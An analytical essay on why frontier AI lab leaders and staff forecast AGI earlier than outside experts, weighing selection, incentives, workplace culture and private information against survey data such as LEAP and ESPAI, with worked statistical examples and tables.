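# Selection, incentives and private evidence behind AI lab insiders' early AGI dates

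## What do lab insiders predict, and what could explain it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. The field has no agreed test for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, counts a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. The founding charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses similar wording. A "timeline" is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and someone with a short timeline expects it soon.

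Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They are large businesses with customers and investors. An insider is anyone who works at one, from the chief executive to a newly hired engineer. Leaders of these companies tend to expect AGI very soon. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted, some leaders placed it one to four years away, while panels of experts mostly expect slower progress.

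Lab insiders' predictions are hard to weigh as evidence. Insiders see the technology more closely than anyone else, but they also chose this work, earn their living from it and spend their days among people who made the same choice.

### What the leaders have said

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* puts that at roughly 2028 or 2029. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with every cognitive ability that humans have, so strong scores on narrow tests would not be enough. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

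His predicted date for AGI moved up quickly during the year. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, says that in April he called AGI very likely within five years, in June he gave three to five years, and in October he gave two to three. The passage of time explains little of this change. The June window ran from about the middle of 2029 to the middle of 2031, and the October one runs from late 2028 to late 2029, so the far end came forward by some 20 months in only four. The actual sequence may be less tidy, since Kanchwala notes that other outlets give different earlier figures, including longer windows in February.

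Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a less demanding definition of AGI than Hassabis does. In November 2026, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%. He defines it as an AI agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. An agent could meet that definition without being able to derive general relativity, since most people couldn't do that either. Legg's date and Hassabis's later one may therefore not conflict, because they are for different levels of AI capability.

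OpenAI's leaders have gone further. Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, published interviews with them for *Time* in August 2026. That month, chief executive Sam Altman said that the company might have an AGI-level system internally by the end of the year, according to ZN.ua's Ukrainian report *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*. In early 2025 he had said only that AGI would "probably get developed" before Donald Trump's presidential term ends in January 2029, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. It is unclear what Altman counts as AGI. When asked for a date in October 2025, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and instead gave a company goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. A goal is not quite a forecast, and an AI that can do AI research might still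 be poor at much other work.

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He gave little definition himself, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the same briefing (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. The term had once mattered legally because an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on it, but Brockman said that this was no longer so.

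Anthropic's date is older. Gizmodo quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Kanchwala gives remarks from the same occasion as "two to three years", which would extend the window into early 2028. Dates reported second-hand commonly shift by about a year, which matters when a forecast depends on whether someone said 2027 or 2028.

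Definitions can shift a date by far more than that. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer (half were earlier and half later) was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two questions sound similar, but full automation also requires businesses to use the machines. So when Brockman says that AGI is here and Hassabis says seven weeks later that it is two to three years off, they don't necessarily disagree about what existing models can do.

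### Executives and everyone else

All five of these people helped found the lab they speak for. An executive's predicted date for AGI reaches investors, customers, possible recruits and governments, and the executive knows this when choosing the words. The prediction may be sincere, but it is also a company communication, unlike an engineer's guess in a private conversation.

Most lab staff do not publish their AGI dates, and when they speak publicly as a group, it may be about something else. For example, the June 2024 letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned about the dangers of advanced AI (covered in Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers*, *Time*). The "insiders' timelines" that the public knows are therefore mostly those of a few famous people, and the press is more likely to repeat their boldest remarks than their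 careful ones.

Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This is a reason not to assume that lab staff agree with their boss. It also counts against any simple explanation in which inside evidence settles the question for everyone who sees it.

### Four explanations

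**Selection** is the process by which people who already expect AGI early are more likely to join a lab, get through its hiring and stay. Altman described something like it in an interview, Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025). OpenAI's pitch to its first recruits was "just come build AGI", which was close to heresy at the time, and Altman reckoned that this filtered out 99% of the world. He was describing how OpenAI found talent, but the pitch also screened for belief. A company that recruits this way will start out full of people who expect AGI soon, before they have learned anything there. But they may simply have read the evidence better than most researchers, who laughed at the idea of fast progress.

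**Incentives** are the money, status and competitive advantage that may lead insiders to state early dates, or to believe them. An executive who privately expects AGI in 2040 but tells investors 2029 is engaging in spin. Someone who sincerely expects 2029, partly because that belief is profitable or comforting, has what psychologists call a motivated belief. The two sound the same in public. Incentives also affect skeptics. Marc Benioff, the head of the business-software company Salesforce, has called the excitement over AGI "hypnosis", as Gizmodo reported, and a company that sells conventional software has reasons to hope he is right.

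**Workplace culture** is the influence of colleagues, leaders and daily talk on a person's beliefs after they join a lab, and it can operate without a financial incentive. If a whole team plans its work around AGI in 2028, a newcomer who expects it in 2045 has to defend that view every week, while a colleague who expects it in 2028 does not. People can also double-count evidence when their colleagues agree. Twenty colleagues who give the same date feel like twenty pieces of evidence, but they count as only two if they all took the date from the same two senior researchers.

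**Private information** is evidence that lab insiders have and outsiders lack, such as results from unreleased models or internal measurements of how much AI speeds up the lab's own research. This advantage shrinks as models are released. When Astra launched, OpenAI expected to give paying ChatGPT users access "in the coming days", according to Fried, so outsiders could soon test the model Brockman had seen. They would have no way to check an AGI-level system that existed only inside the company, which is what Altman spoke of in August.

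All four explanations can be true of the same remark. 澎湃新闻 reported that Hassabis based his October date partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company he also heads. He presumably sees its results before outsiders do, which is private information. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion from investors in May 2026, which is an incentive. Kanchwala relates that Hassabis has wanted since childhood to build AI that could answer basic scientific questions, which looks like selection. We can't tell from his forecast of "two to three years" how much each contributed.

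Private information differs from the other explanations because it depends on how close AGI actually is. Selection, incentives and culture would produce much the same early dates whether AGI were three years away or thirty. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of lab staff would forecast AGI within five years if it really were that close, and that 70% would do so even if it were decades away. Hearing one of them make that forecast should then raise a listener's odds on early AGI only slightly, by a factor of 80/70, or about 1.1. If only 20% would make it in the distant case, the factor is 4. Private information widens the gap between the two shares, whereas selection, incentives and culture raise the share who would say "soon" regardless.

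The same arithmetic limits what a sceptic can claim. A multiplier near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged, so proving that Altman profits from early dates would show that his word is weak evidence, but would not show anything about when AGI will arrive.

### Five tests

To distinguish these explanations, it would help to know what the same insiders thought before they joined a lab, what they say in private, and what they say after they leave. It would also help to know how accurate their forecasts are and whether well-informed outsiders come to agree with them. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were the only one that applied.

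| Test | Selection | Incentives | Workplace culture | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs before joining | Already early | No earlier than those of similar people who went elsewhere | No earlier than those of similar people; they shift gradually after arrival | No earlier than those of similar people; they shift on access to unreleased results |
| What insiders say in private | Same dates as in public | Later dates if the public ones are spin; same dates if the belief is motivated | Same dates, though anonymous answers show more doubt than office talk | Same dates or earlier, for reasons they cannot publish |
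| What they say after leaving | Early dates persist | Dates drift later once money and status no longer depend on them | Dates drift towards those of the new workplace | Dates hold at first, then follow public news as inside knowledge ages |
| Accuracy | Depends on whether the belief they arrived with was right | Too early on average, most of all where a claim helps the company | Colleagues make the same errors | Better than equally skilled outsiders, above all on the near future |
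| Whether informed outsiders come to agree | No, unless public evidence moves them | No, unless they gain a stake of their own | No, unless they join the same circles | Yes, once they see the same evidence |

None of the tests is conclusive. Someone who leaves a lab may keep shares in it, and so still have a financial incentive to predict early AGI. People may also leave because they have already changed their minds, in which case their later AGI dates are weak evidence about the effect of leaving. An insider with a motivated belief will sincerely repeat it to a close friend, so private candour rules out little besides spin.

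Accurate forecasts over a short period are not decisive evidence that lab insiders have private information. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups expected progress to be slower than it was. This counts in the leaders' favour, but a group that a lab selected purely for optimism would also score well whenever progress was fast, even with no inside knowledge. Insiders with private information should also be able to predict which abilities will arrive first and which will lag.

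Agreement from outsiders has a similar weakness. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models that project from growth in computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This is consistent with outsiders gradually seeing what insiders saw first, but some of the movement may be deference, because outside forecasters also read interviews with Altman and Hassabis. Hassabis has moved his own date earlier too, so outsiders can move a long way towards his old date without closing the gap to his current one. Forecasts that people wrote down before they had any tie to a lab avoid most of these problems, because neither a lab salary nor an unreleased model can have influenced them.

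## How far do lab staff differ from similar researchers outside?

Founders such as Altman and Hassabis publicly give early dates for AGI, but the engineers and researchers who work for them may not expect it as soon. Finding out requires a survey that asks lab staff and comparable people elsewhere the same questions.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of its first three surveys. The median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of frontier labs do, and people in the AI industry forecast much the same things as computer scientists, economists and policy experts. These findings suggest that lab leaders expect faster progress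 than both their own staff and outsiders do, though the evidence would be much stronger if more lab staff had answered.

### Who is on the panel

339 experts completed at least one of the three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute wanted people whom a policymaker would consult. It invited highly cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, and research staff at think tanks. For industry, it looked for people who had contributed to frontier models or worked at AI companies that had raised a lot of money.

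About 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy, also answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence.

Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. Experts earn about $167 per survey, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. Most questions come with written rules for deciding the answer later, which avoids much of the vagueness of the word "AGI". One question, for example, asks what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide in 2030.

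When Murphy and colleagues compare "industry" with other experts, though, about three-quarters of the industry group works outside the five leading AI companies, which the institute lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts work at one of those five. Another 21 have some other link to the front of the field, such as a job at one of the 30 best-funded AI companies. The remaining 35 entered the panel by other routes, including academic papers and referrals.

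Lab staff were also less likely to respond. Employees of top AI labs (here, the ten labs behind the 20 models trained with the most computing power) made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered, so they were about 40% as likely to respond as the others invited. To compensate, Murphy and colleagues gave each lab respondent roughly double weight, as pollsters do with groups that respond less often. This raised the labs' share of the averages to 16%.

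Weighting can correct for the number of lab staff in the sample, but not for a difference between the lab staff who answered and those who didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all lab staff expect AGI within five years, and that this half is a third as likely to answer a survey as the other half. Only a quarter of the lab respondents will then expect AGI within five years, and doubling the weight of every lab respondent won't change that share.

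The bias could run in either direction. Someone who expects AGI in two years may be too busy to join a panel that will last at least three, and $167 is unlikely to persuade them. A doubter may hesitate to put an unpopular view in writing. Non-response has mattered in this field before. Murphy and colleagues mention an earlier survey of AI researchers in which respondents had less experience and fewer citations than non-respondents, and people with these traits tended to give earlier dates.

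### The panel and the lab leaders

Murphy and colleagues compare the panel's forecasts with public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. They acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable, because the leaders were not answering LEAP's questions. Some of the contrasts are still stark. In August 2025 Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied to a social media post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, and called the estimate "about right". The median expert on the panel expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

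Jobs are a poor guide to AGI dates, however, because businesses also have to adopt the technology. One panelist wrote that major systems take longer than four or five years to change, even when the technology advances quickly.

The panel's question about AI capabilities is closer to what lab leaders talk about. It describes three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. A "moderate" scenario falls in between. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

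Bouchard (2025) objected to that result in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, arguing that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no option that described this, and the choice of scenarios might have nudged everyone towards faster forecasts. Murphy replied that respondents only had to choose the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Murphy added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If Bouchard is right about the nudge, the panel disagrees with the lab leaders more than the published figures suggest.

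The other objection was about what the numbers mean, and it led to a correction. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The answers are forecasts of a vote share, which is different from a probability. Someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist who expected 30% of colleagues to pick the slow scenario would have answered "30%" however sure they were of that figure. By 2 December 2025 the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its online announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

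The mistake also affects comparisons between groups. An OpenAI engineer who is 95% sure of rapid progress may still expect only half of the panel to agree that it has happened, and so answer 50%. A question about other people's future opinions can therefore make groups look more alike than they are. But the scenarios are only one of the 14 questions that Murphy and colleagues used to compare groups, and most of the others are about things that can be counted.

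### Why 2050 is not the opposite of 2029

LEAP asked directly about AGI in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a headline median date of 2050. In April 2026, Hassabis called AGI very likely within five years, or by about 2031. The difference between these dates is not a reliable measure of the gap between insiders and outsiders, because the two forecasts differ in several ways.

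Under the panel's demanding definition of AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that existed only inside OpenAI, like the one Altman talked about in August 2026, would not count. Legg's "Minimal AGI" could arrive years before a system that met LEAP's definition.

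Panelists also had to predict when more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that such a system existed. This probably makes their forecast dates somewhat later, because experts can be slow to agree. Brockman's belief that OpenAI has reached AGI would not count until a majority of the panel shared it.

The most important difference is that the panel's median date of 2050 assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held all of the panel's median views would see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because medians from many people don't combine as neatly as one person's beliefs, but it shows that the headline date makes the panel seem to expect AGI sooner than it does.

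These differences might explain a good part of the gap for Legg, but they explain much less of it for Hassabis, because his idea of AGI is at least as ambitious as LEAP's about what the system can do, even though it leaves out price and sale. He thought AGI very likely by 2031, while the panel's figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039. No plausible adjustment for cost or slow agreement closes that gap, so Hassabis and the median expert do disagree.

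A forecast of a later date is not necessarily more careful. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

This survey adds little to the comparison between lab staff and outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives a single AGI date for all experts and a separate one, 2047, for superforecasters. It does not give separate dates for industry and academia, or for the 20 or so experts at leading companies.

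### Industry staff and other experts

The comparison between types of expert therefore rests on the first three surveys. Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress, and compared the four types of expert in pairs. Six pairs across 68 forecasts gave 408 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 32 of them (7.8%), when about 20 would be expected by chance.

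They describe 32 significant results out of 408 comparisons as similar to what chance would give, and conclude that the four types of expert largely predict similar futures. That is a little generous, because 32 would be surprising if the comparisons were independent. But they are far from independent. The same person's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 tend to lean the same way, so a few unusual respondents could produce a cluster of significant results. At most, there are weak signs of some difference between the types of expert, and half of the comparisons don't involve industry at all.

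Larger groups on the same panel do show clear differences. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts. Superforecasters predicted less progress than the experts in 26% and more in 4%. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. So the questions can detect disagreement between groups when it is large and enough people answer.

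The experts also disagree widely among themselves. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least 50% of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less. Knowing whether a panelist works in industry or at a university barely helps predict their answer. The RAND review similarly found that colleagues who look at the same data still disagree about timelines.

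### A second survey of AI company employees

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked a new group of people about similar scenarios for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). In their rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. Participants judged which scenario an expert panel would consider the best match. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the rapid scenario.

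| Group | People in final sample | Average chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 14.0% | 7–20% |
| AI experts (27 from industry, 25 from policy) | 52 | 16.1% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 12.6% | 5–15% |
| General public | 401 | 18.1% | 5–25% |

The groups' average probabilities for rapid progress differ by less than six percentage points, and the general public's is the highest. The AI experts' average is about two points above the economists', while the middle half of the AI experts' estimates spans 15 points. On this evidence, working on AI for a living makes little difference to how likely someone thinks rapid progress is.

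But the table has no row for company employees. Karger and colleagues combine them with policy researchers in most of their analyses, so averaging would hide any difference between the two groups. The 27 industry staff come from a range of companies that build or apply frontier models, including well-funded start-ups, so fewer than 27 work at frontier labs. The rapid scenario also requires robots that can help in any home or factory. Neither Hassabis nor Legg includes robots in his definition of AGI, so a lab employee could expect AGI in 2028 and still give the rapid scenario a low probability.

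The response rate was lower than LEAP's. The team contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. Researchers at frontier labs are well paid and short of time, so they are among the people least likely to accept that offer. Karger and colleagues warn that their sample may have missed the people in industry with the most extreme expectations.

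AI experts and economists give rapid AI progress similar odds but disagree more about its effects. If the rapid scenario came true, AI experts predicted annual US economic growth of 5.3% by 2050, while economists predicted 3.5%. This may be part of why AI insiders sound so much bolder than economists in public.

The largest survey in the field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which had 2,778 respondents in its 2023 round. ESPAI recruits people through their papers at major AI conferences, and its median of 2047, which the RAND review cited, pools university and company researchers. That figure is useful as a picture of what published researchers thought in 2023, but it can't show whether those at labs expected AGI sooner. If even 300 respondents (an invented number) had worked at frontier labs, analyzing their answers separately could reveal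 quite small differences. It would still leave out lab employees who don't publish, as many engineers don't, because they would never have been invited.

### What twenty people can reveal

We can use assumed numbers to estimate how large a difference would have to be for a survey like LEAP to detect it. Suppose 20 lab insiders and 60 similar outsiders each say how many years they expect to wait for AGI. Such answers tend to vary in proportion to their size, so a change from 5 years to 10 is comparable to one from 20 to 40, and it makes sense to compare their logarithms. Suppose also that the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group. If the typical answer is 20 years, about two-thirds of people will then give an answer between 9 and 45.

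The uncertainty in the difference between the two group averages is

0.8 × √(1/20 + 1/60) ≈ 0.21.

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, which requires the difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error. Here that is a difference of 0.58 on the log scale, so the survey would reliably detect a gap only if one group expected to wait at least about 1.8 times as long as the other.

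| If outsiders typically expect to wait 20 years and insiders expect to wait | Ratio | Chance that the survey finds a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 1.25 | 19% |
| 13 years | 1.5 | 50% |
| 11 years | 1.8 | 81% |
| 8 years | 2.5 | 99% |

If insiders expected AGI in 13 years rather than 20, the difference might affect where they work and how they save, but the survey would fail to detect it half of the time.

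LEAP's published comparison is weaker than this example because it doesn't isolate the 20 people at leading companies. It compares all 76 industry experts with, for example, all 76 computer scientists. If the 20 expected to wait half as long as everyone else, and the other 56 industry experts thought just as the computer scientists do, the rank-based test that Murphy and colleagues used would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time, given the same spread of 0.8. Even if all 20 expected a shorter wait than every computer scientist, the test would find a significant difference only about four times in five. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between types of expert have less statistical power than their other tests.

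Still, the lab employees who answered LEAP can't have been uniformly extreme. Industry was one side of 204 of the 408 comparisons, and if lab staff had been far ahead of everyone else on every question, well over 100 of those 204 should have been significant. Only 32 were significant in the entire set. Most of these employees probably did not share the expectations that their leaders were voicing in 2025. A twofold difference on every question should have produced some 40 or 50 significant results on average, so the low count is also evidence against that, but only weak evidence because the answers to different questions are so closely related. The comparisons could easily have missed a 1.25-fold or 1.5-fold difference.

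All of this applies only to the people who answered. If the staff with the earliest dates ignored the invitation, LEAP's 20 respondents might not represent the labs. Some of the outsiders may also be close to the labs. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. The institute counted anyone who works on AI safety as having such ties. These people may read the same blogs and go to the same conferences as lab staff. Murphy and colleagues found that reducing their weight made no meaningful difference to the overall results, but their tests comparing types of expert used unweighted data.

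"No systematic difference" is therefore a reasonable description of the AI industry as a whole, but whether it describes frontier labs is an open question. If it held for ordinary lab staff, that would count against all four explanations of early dates. Each predicts that staff will expect AGI earlier than similar people elsewhere, though the private-information explanation does so only if what the labs know points to an early date. Only the executives' early dates would then be left to explain, and executives have more at stake than their staff and may also see more of the evidence.

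## Did insiders expect AGI early before they joined?

Roughly ten years before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, Shane Legg was forecasting AGI for about 2025. Dario Amodei worried about advanced AI in 2013, when he was still a biophysicist, but he gave no date for AGI then or in a long 2017 interview. Legg's history is what selection would lead us to expect, though Amodei's fits less well.

Selection can act at several points in a career, and weak effects at each point add up to a strong one.

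### From choosing a field to speaking in public

Legg made his forecast before his career in AI. According to a 2023 TIME profile, he was working as a software engineer and made it after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and began a PhD in AI in 2003. Someone who thought human-level AI was a century away would have had less reason to do that.

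Amodei also changed fields, but because of recent progress in AI. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had hoped to understand intelligence by studying the brain. By the time he finished his training, AI was working much better than when he started, and building intelligence looked like a better way to understand it.

The next step is applying for a job. In a 2017 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Amodei said that OpenAI and DeepMind probably spent the most time thinking about AGI, which made them the obvious employers for a researcher who cared about it. Some applicants also came through groups with strong views on AGI. For example, 80,000 Hours was coaching people for jobs at places like OpenAI because it wanted those people to make AI safer, and someone who expects nothing like AGI for centuries rarely asks for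 that kind of coaching.

The evidence about hiring is mixed. Legg told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what the risks were, to "see how they react to it". Many people found the idea "completely bonkers", and he thought it important that recruits be comfortable with it. He was testing for an open mind rather than agreement, but candidates who already expected AGI soon would have found the conversation easier. Amodei described a very high bar for machine learning skill at OpenAI, and told Wiblin that cultural fit would not be a barrier. He also said that many of the 55 or so staff, though not all, thought in terms of eventually reaching AGI. If OpenAI hired mainly for skill, that view must have been common mostly because of who applied, and Altman's "just come build AGI" pitch would have attracted people who held it.

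It is harder to say how departures affect the mix, because it is unknown whether more doubters or more alarmed staff leave. Employees who decide that AGI is far off may lose interest and go, which would leave earlier dates behind. But others leave because they think AGI is close and dangerous. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives several examples. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". Few people would risk that kind of money over a danger they expected in 2060, so these departures probably remove some of the earliest dates from the labs.

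Public forecasts are also a selected sample, and the direction of the selection may have changed. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from the end of 2009, Legg told a reader that most AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet and left AGI out of their papers for fear that other academics would call them cranks. Stigma hid early dates then. Today a lab leader makes headlines by predicting AGI in 2028, but probably wouldn't by predicting 2045.

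### How far selection alone can move a date

Suppose that AI researchers as a whole have a median expected wait of 20 years, and that the natural logarithms of their answers have a standard deviation of 0.8. These are the same invented figures as for the outsiders in the earlier survey example. Now suppose that labs recruit only the tenth of researchers who expect AGI soonest. Everyone they hire will expect it within about 7.2 years. The median recruit is at the 5th percentile of the whole profession, which is 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, and so expects to wait

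20 × e^(−1.645 × 0.8) ≈ 5.4 years.

In a survey, the profession would expect to wait almost four times as long for AGI as the lab's staff would. The gap exists even though nobody in this example has lied, had a financial reason to favor any date, or seen an unreleased model.

Real labs need skilled people, so they don't recruit by a strict cut-off. Such a cut-off would also leave no one on the staff who expected to wait more than 7.2 years for AGI, whereas colleagues in this field are known to disagree widely. Several weak filters are more plausible. Suppose that at each of four stages (choosing the field, applying, being hired and staying), a person who expects half as long a wait as someone else is 1.25 times as likely to get through. Each stage then multiplies the median expected wait by about 0.81, while the spread of opinion stays the same.

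| Advantage, at each stage, of someone who expects half the wait | Median after one stage | Median after two stages | Median after four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as likely to get through | 18.3 years | 16.8 years | 14.1 years |
| 1.25 times | 16.3 years | 13.2 years | 8.8 years |
| 1.5 times | 13.8 years | 9.5 years | 4.5 years |

Four filters that each give a 1.5-fold advantage together have a larger effect than hiring only the tenth of candidates with the earliest AGI dates, and an interviewer might not notice any one of them.

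The LEAP survey gives a rough idea of which row is realistic for ordinary staff. A lab median of 8.8 years would be less than half the profession's median, and LEAP's results are weak evidence against a difference that large, at least among the lab employees who answered. The survey could easily have missed the 1.4-fold difference in the top row. So either selection has been fairly mild for most staff, or the people it affected most didn't answer.

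Public attention can then make a lab look extreme even if its staff are only moderately selected for early AGI dates. If five people were picked at random from the lab with a median of 8.8 years, the one who expects AGI soonest would typically expect it in about 3.6 years, and the press might quote only that person. Lab leaders are not a random sample, but a company can supply the press with very early dates even if its typical engineer expects AGI much later.

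None of this shows how much weight the recruits' dates deserve. Researchers' forecasts differ partly because some of them know more, and partly because of things unrelated to knowledge, such as a generally hopeful temperament. Suppose that these two sources are independent and that each accounts for half of the variation. A researcher whose date is far from the average is then, on average, halfway there because of knowledge and the other halfway because of temperament. Keeping only the part that comes from knowledge gives

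20 × e^(−½ × 1.645 × 0.8) ≈ 10.4 years.

This is regression to the mean, the same effect that makes the children of very tall parents tend to be tall, but less tall than their parents. A listener who began at 20 years and knew how the lab recruited should move to about 10.4 years rather than 5.4. The figure would be 14.4 years if knowledge accounted for only a quarter of the variation, and 7.5 if it accounted for three-quarters. The views of a heavily selected group can therefore still be a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but no one has measured how much of the variation comes from knowledge.

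### Why people overrate the work they choose

The economist Eric Van den Steen made a more general argument of this kind in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004). In his model, people start with different beliefs about which actions will succeed. Nobody has better information than anyone else, and people are as likely to overestimate an option as to underestimate it. Each person picks the option that looks best to them. Because they are more likely to pick an option they have overestimated, people are on average too optimistic about the option they choose.

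Suppose a researcher is choosing between five projects, each of which really has a 50% chance of success, and their estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. Their estimates will average about 50% across all five projects, but about 62% for the favourite. With only two projects, the average for the favourite would be 56%. The effect grows with the number of options and with how much people disagree about them.

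This depends on how people treat disagreement. A researcher who thought that colleagues' doubts reflected evidence should lower the estimate for the favourite. The people in Van den Steen's model don't, because they think that those who disagree started from the wrong beliefs. The comments under Legg's 2009 post contain a real example. Carl Shulman, a reader, pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, disagreed very strongly with Legg's forecast. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, but he added that Tenenbaum approached the question from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to help much with AGI.

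The model is about whether a chosen project will succeed, so it applies to AGI dates only indirectly. It fits best where an early date was a reason for choosing the project, as it was for Legg. It also suggests that researchers will overrate their own lab's approach more than a rival's. Surveying staff at each lab about which company will reach AGI first could test this.

In *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010), Van den Steen extended the argument to whole firms. People again start with different beliefs, and employees' decisions affect how well the firm does. Managers therefore prefer to hire people who will make the decisions the managers think are right, and applicants prefer firms where they expect to agree with the boss. This makes beliefs within the firm more alike even if nobody values conformity for its own sake. Shared experience then makes them more alike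 still, but that happens after people join, so it is part of workplace culture rather than selection.

In Van den Steen's model, employees agree most where their decisions matter most. Researchers who decide how to use billions of dollars' worth of a lab's computing power should therefore agree with one another more than payroll staff do. This could help explain why executives sound more alike than the LEAP respondents, but executives also have other things in common, including large shareholdings.

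### Forecasts from before the boom

Older forecasts provide a partial test, because they come from a time when AGI research offered little money or status. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses public predictions compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The median person working on AGI gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates still, while people outside all three groups gave later dates than the AI researchers. The samples were small, with only 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else.

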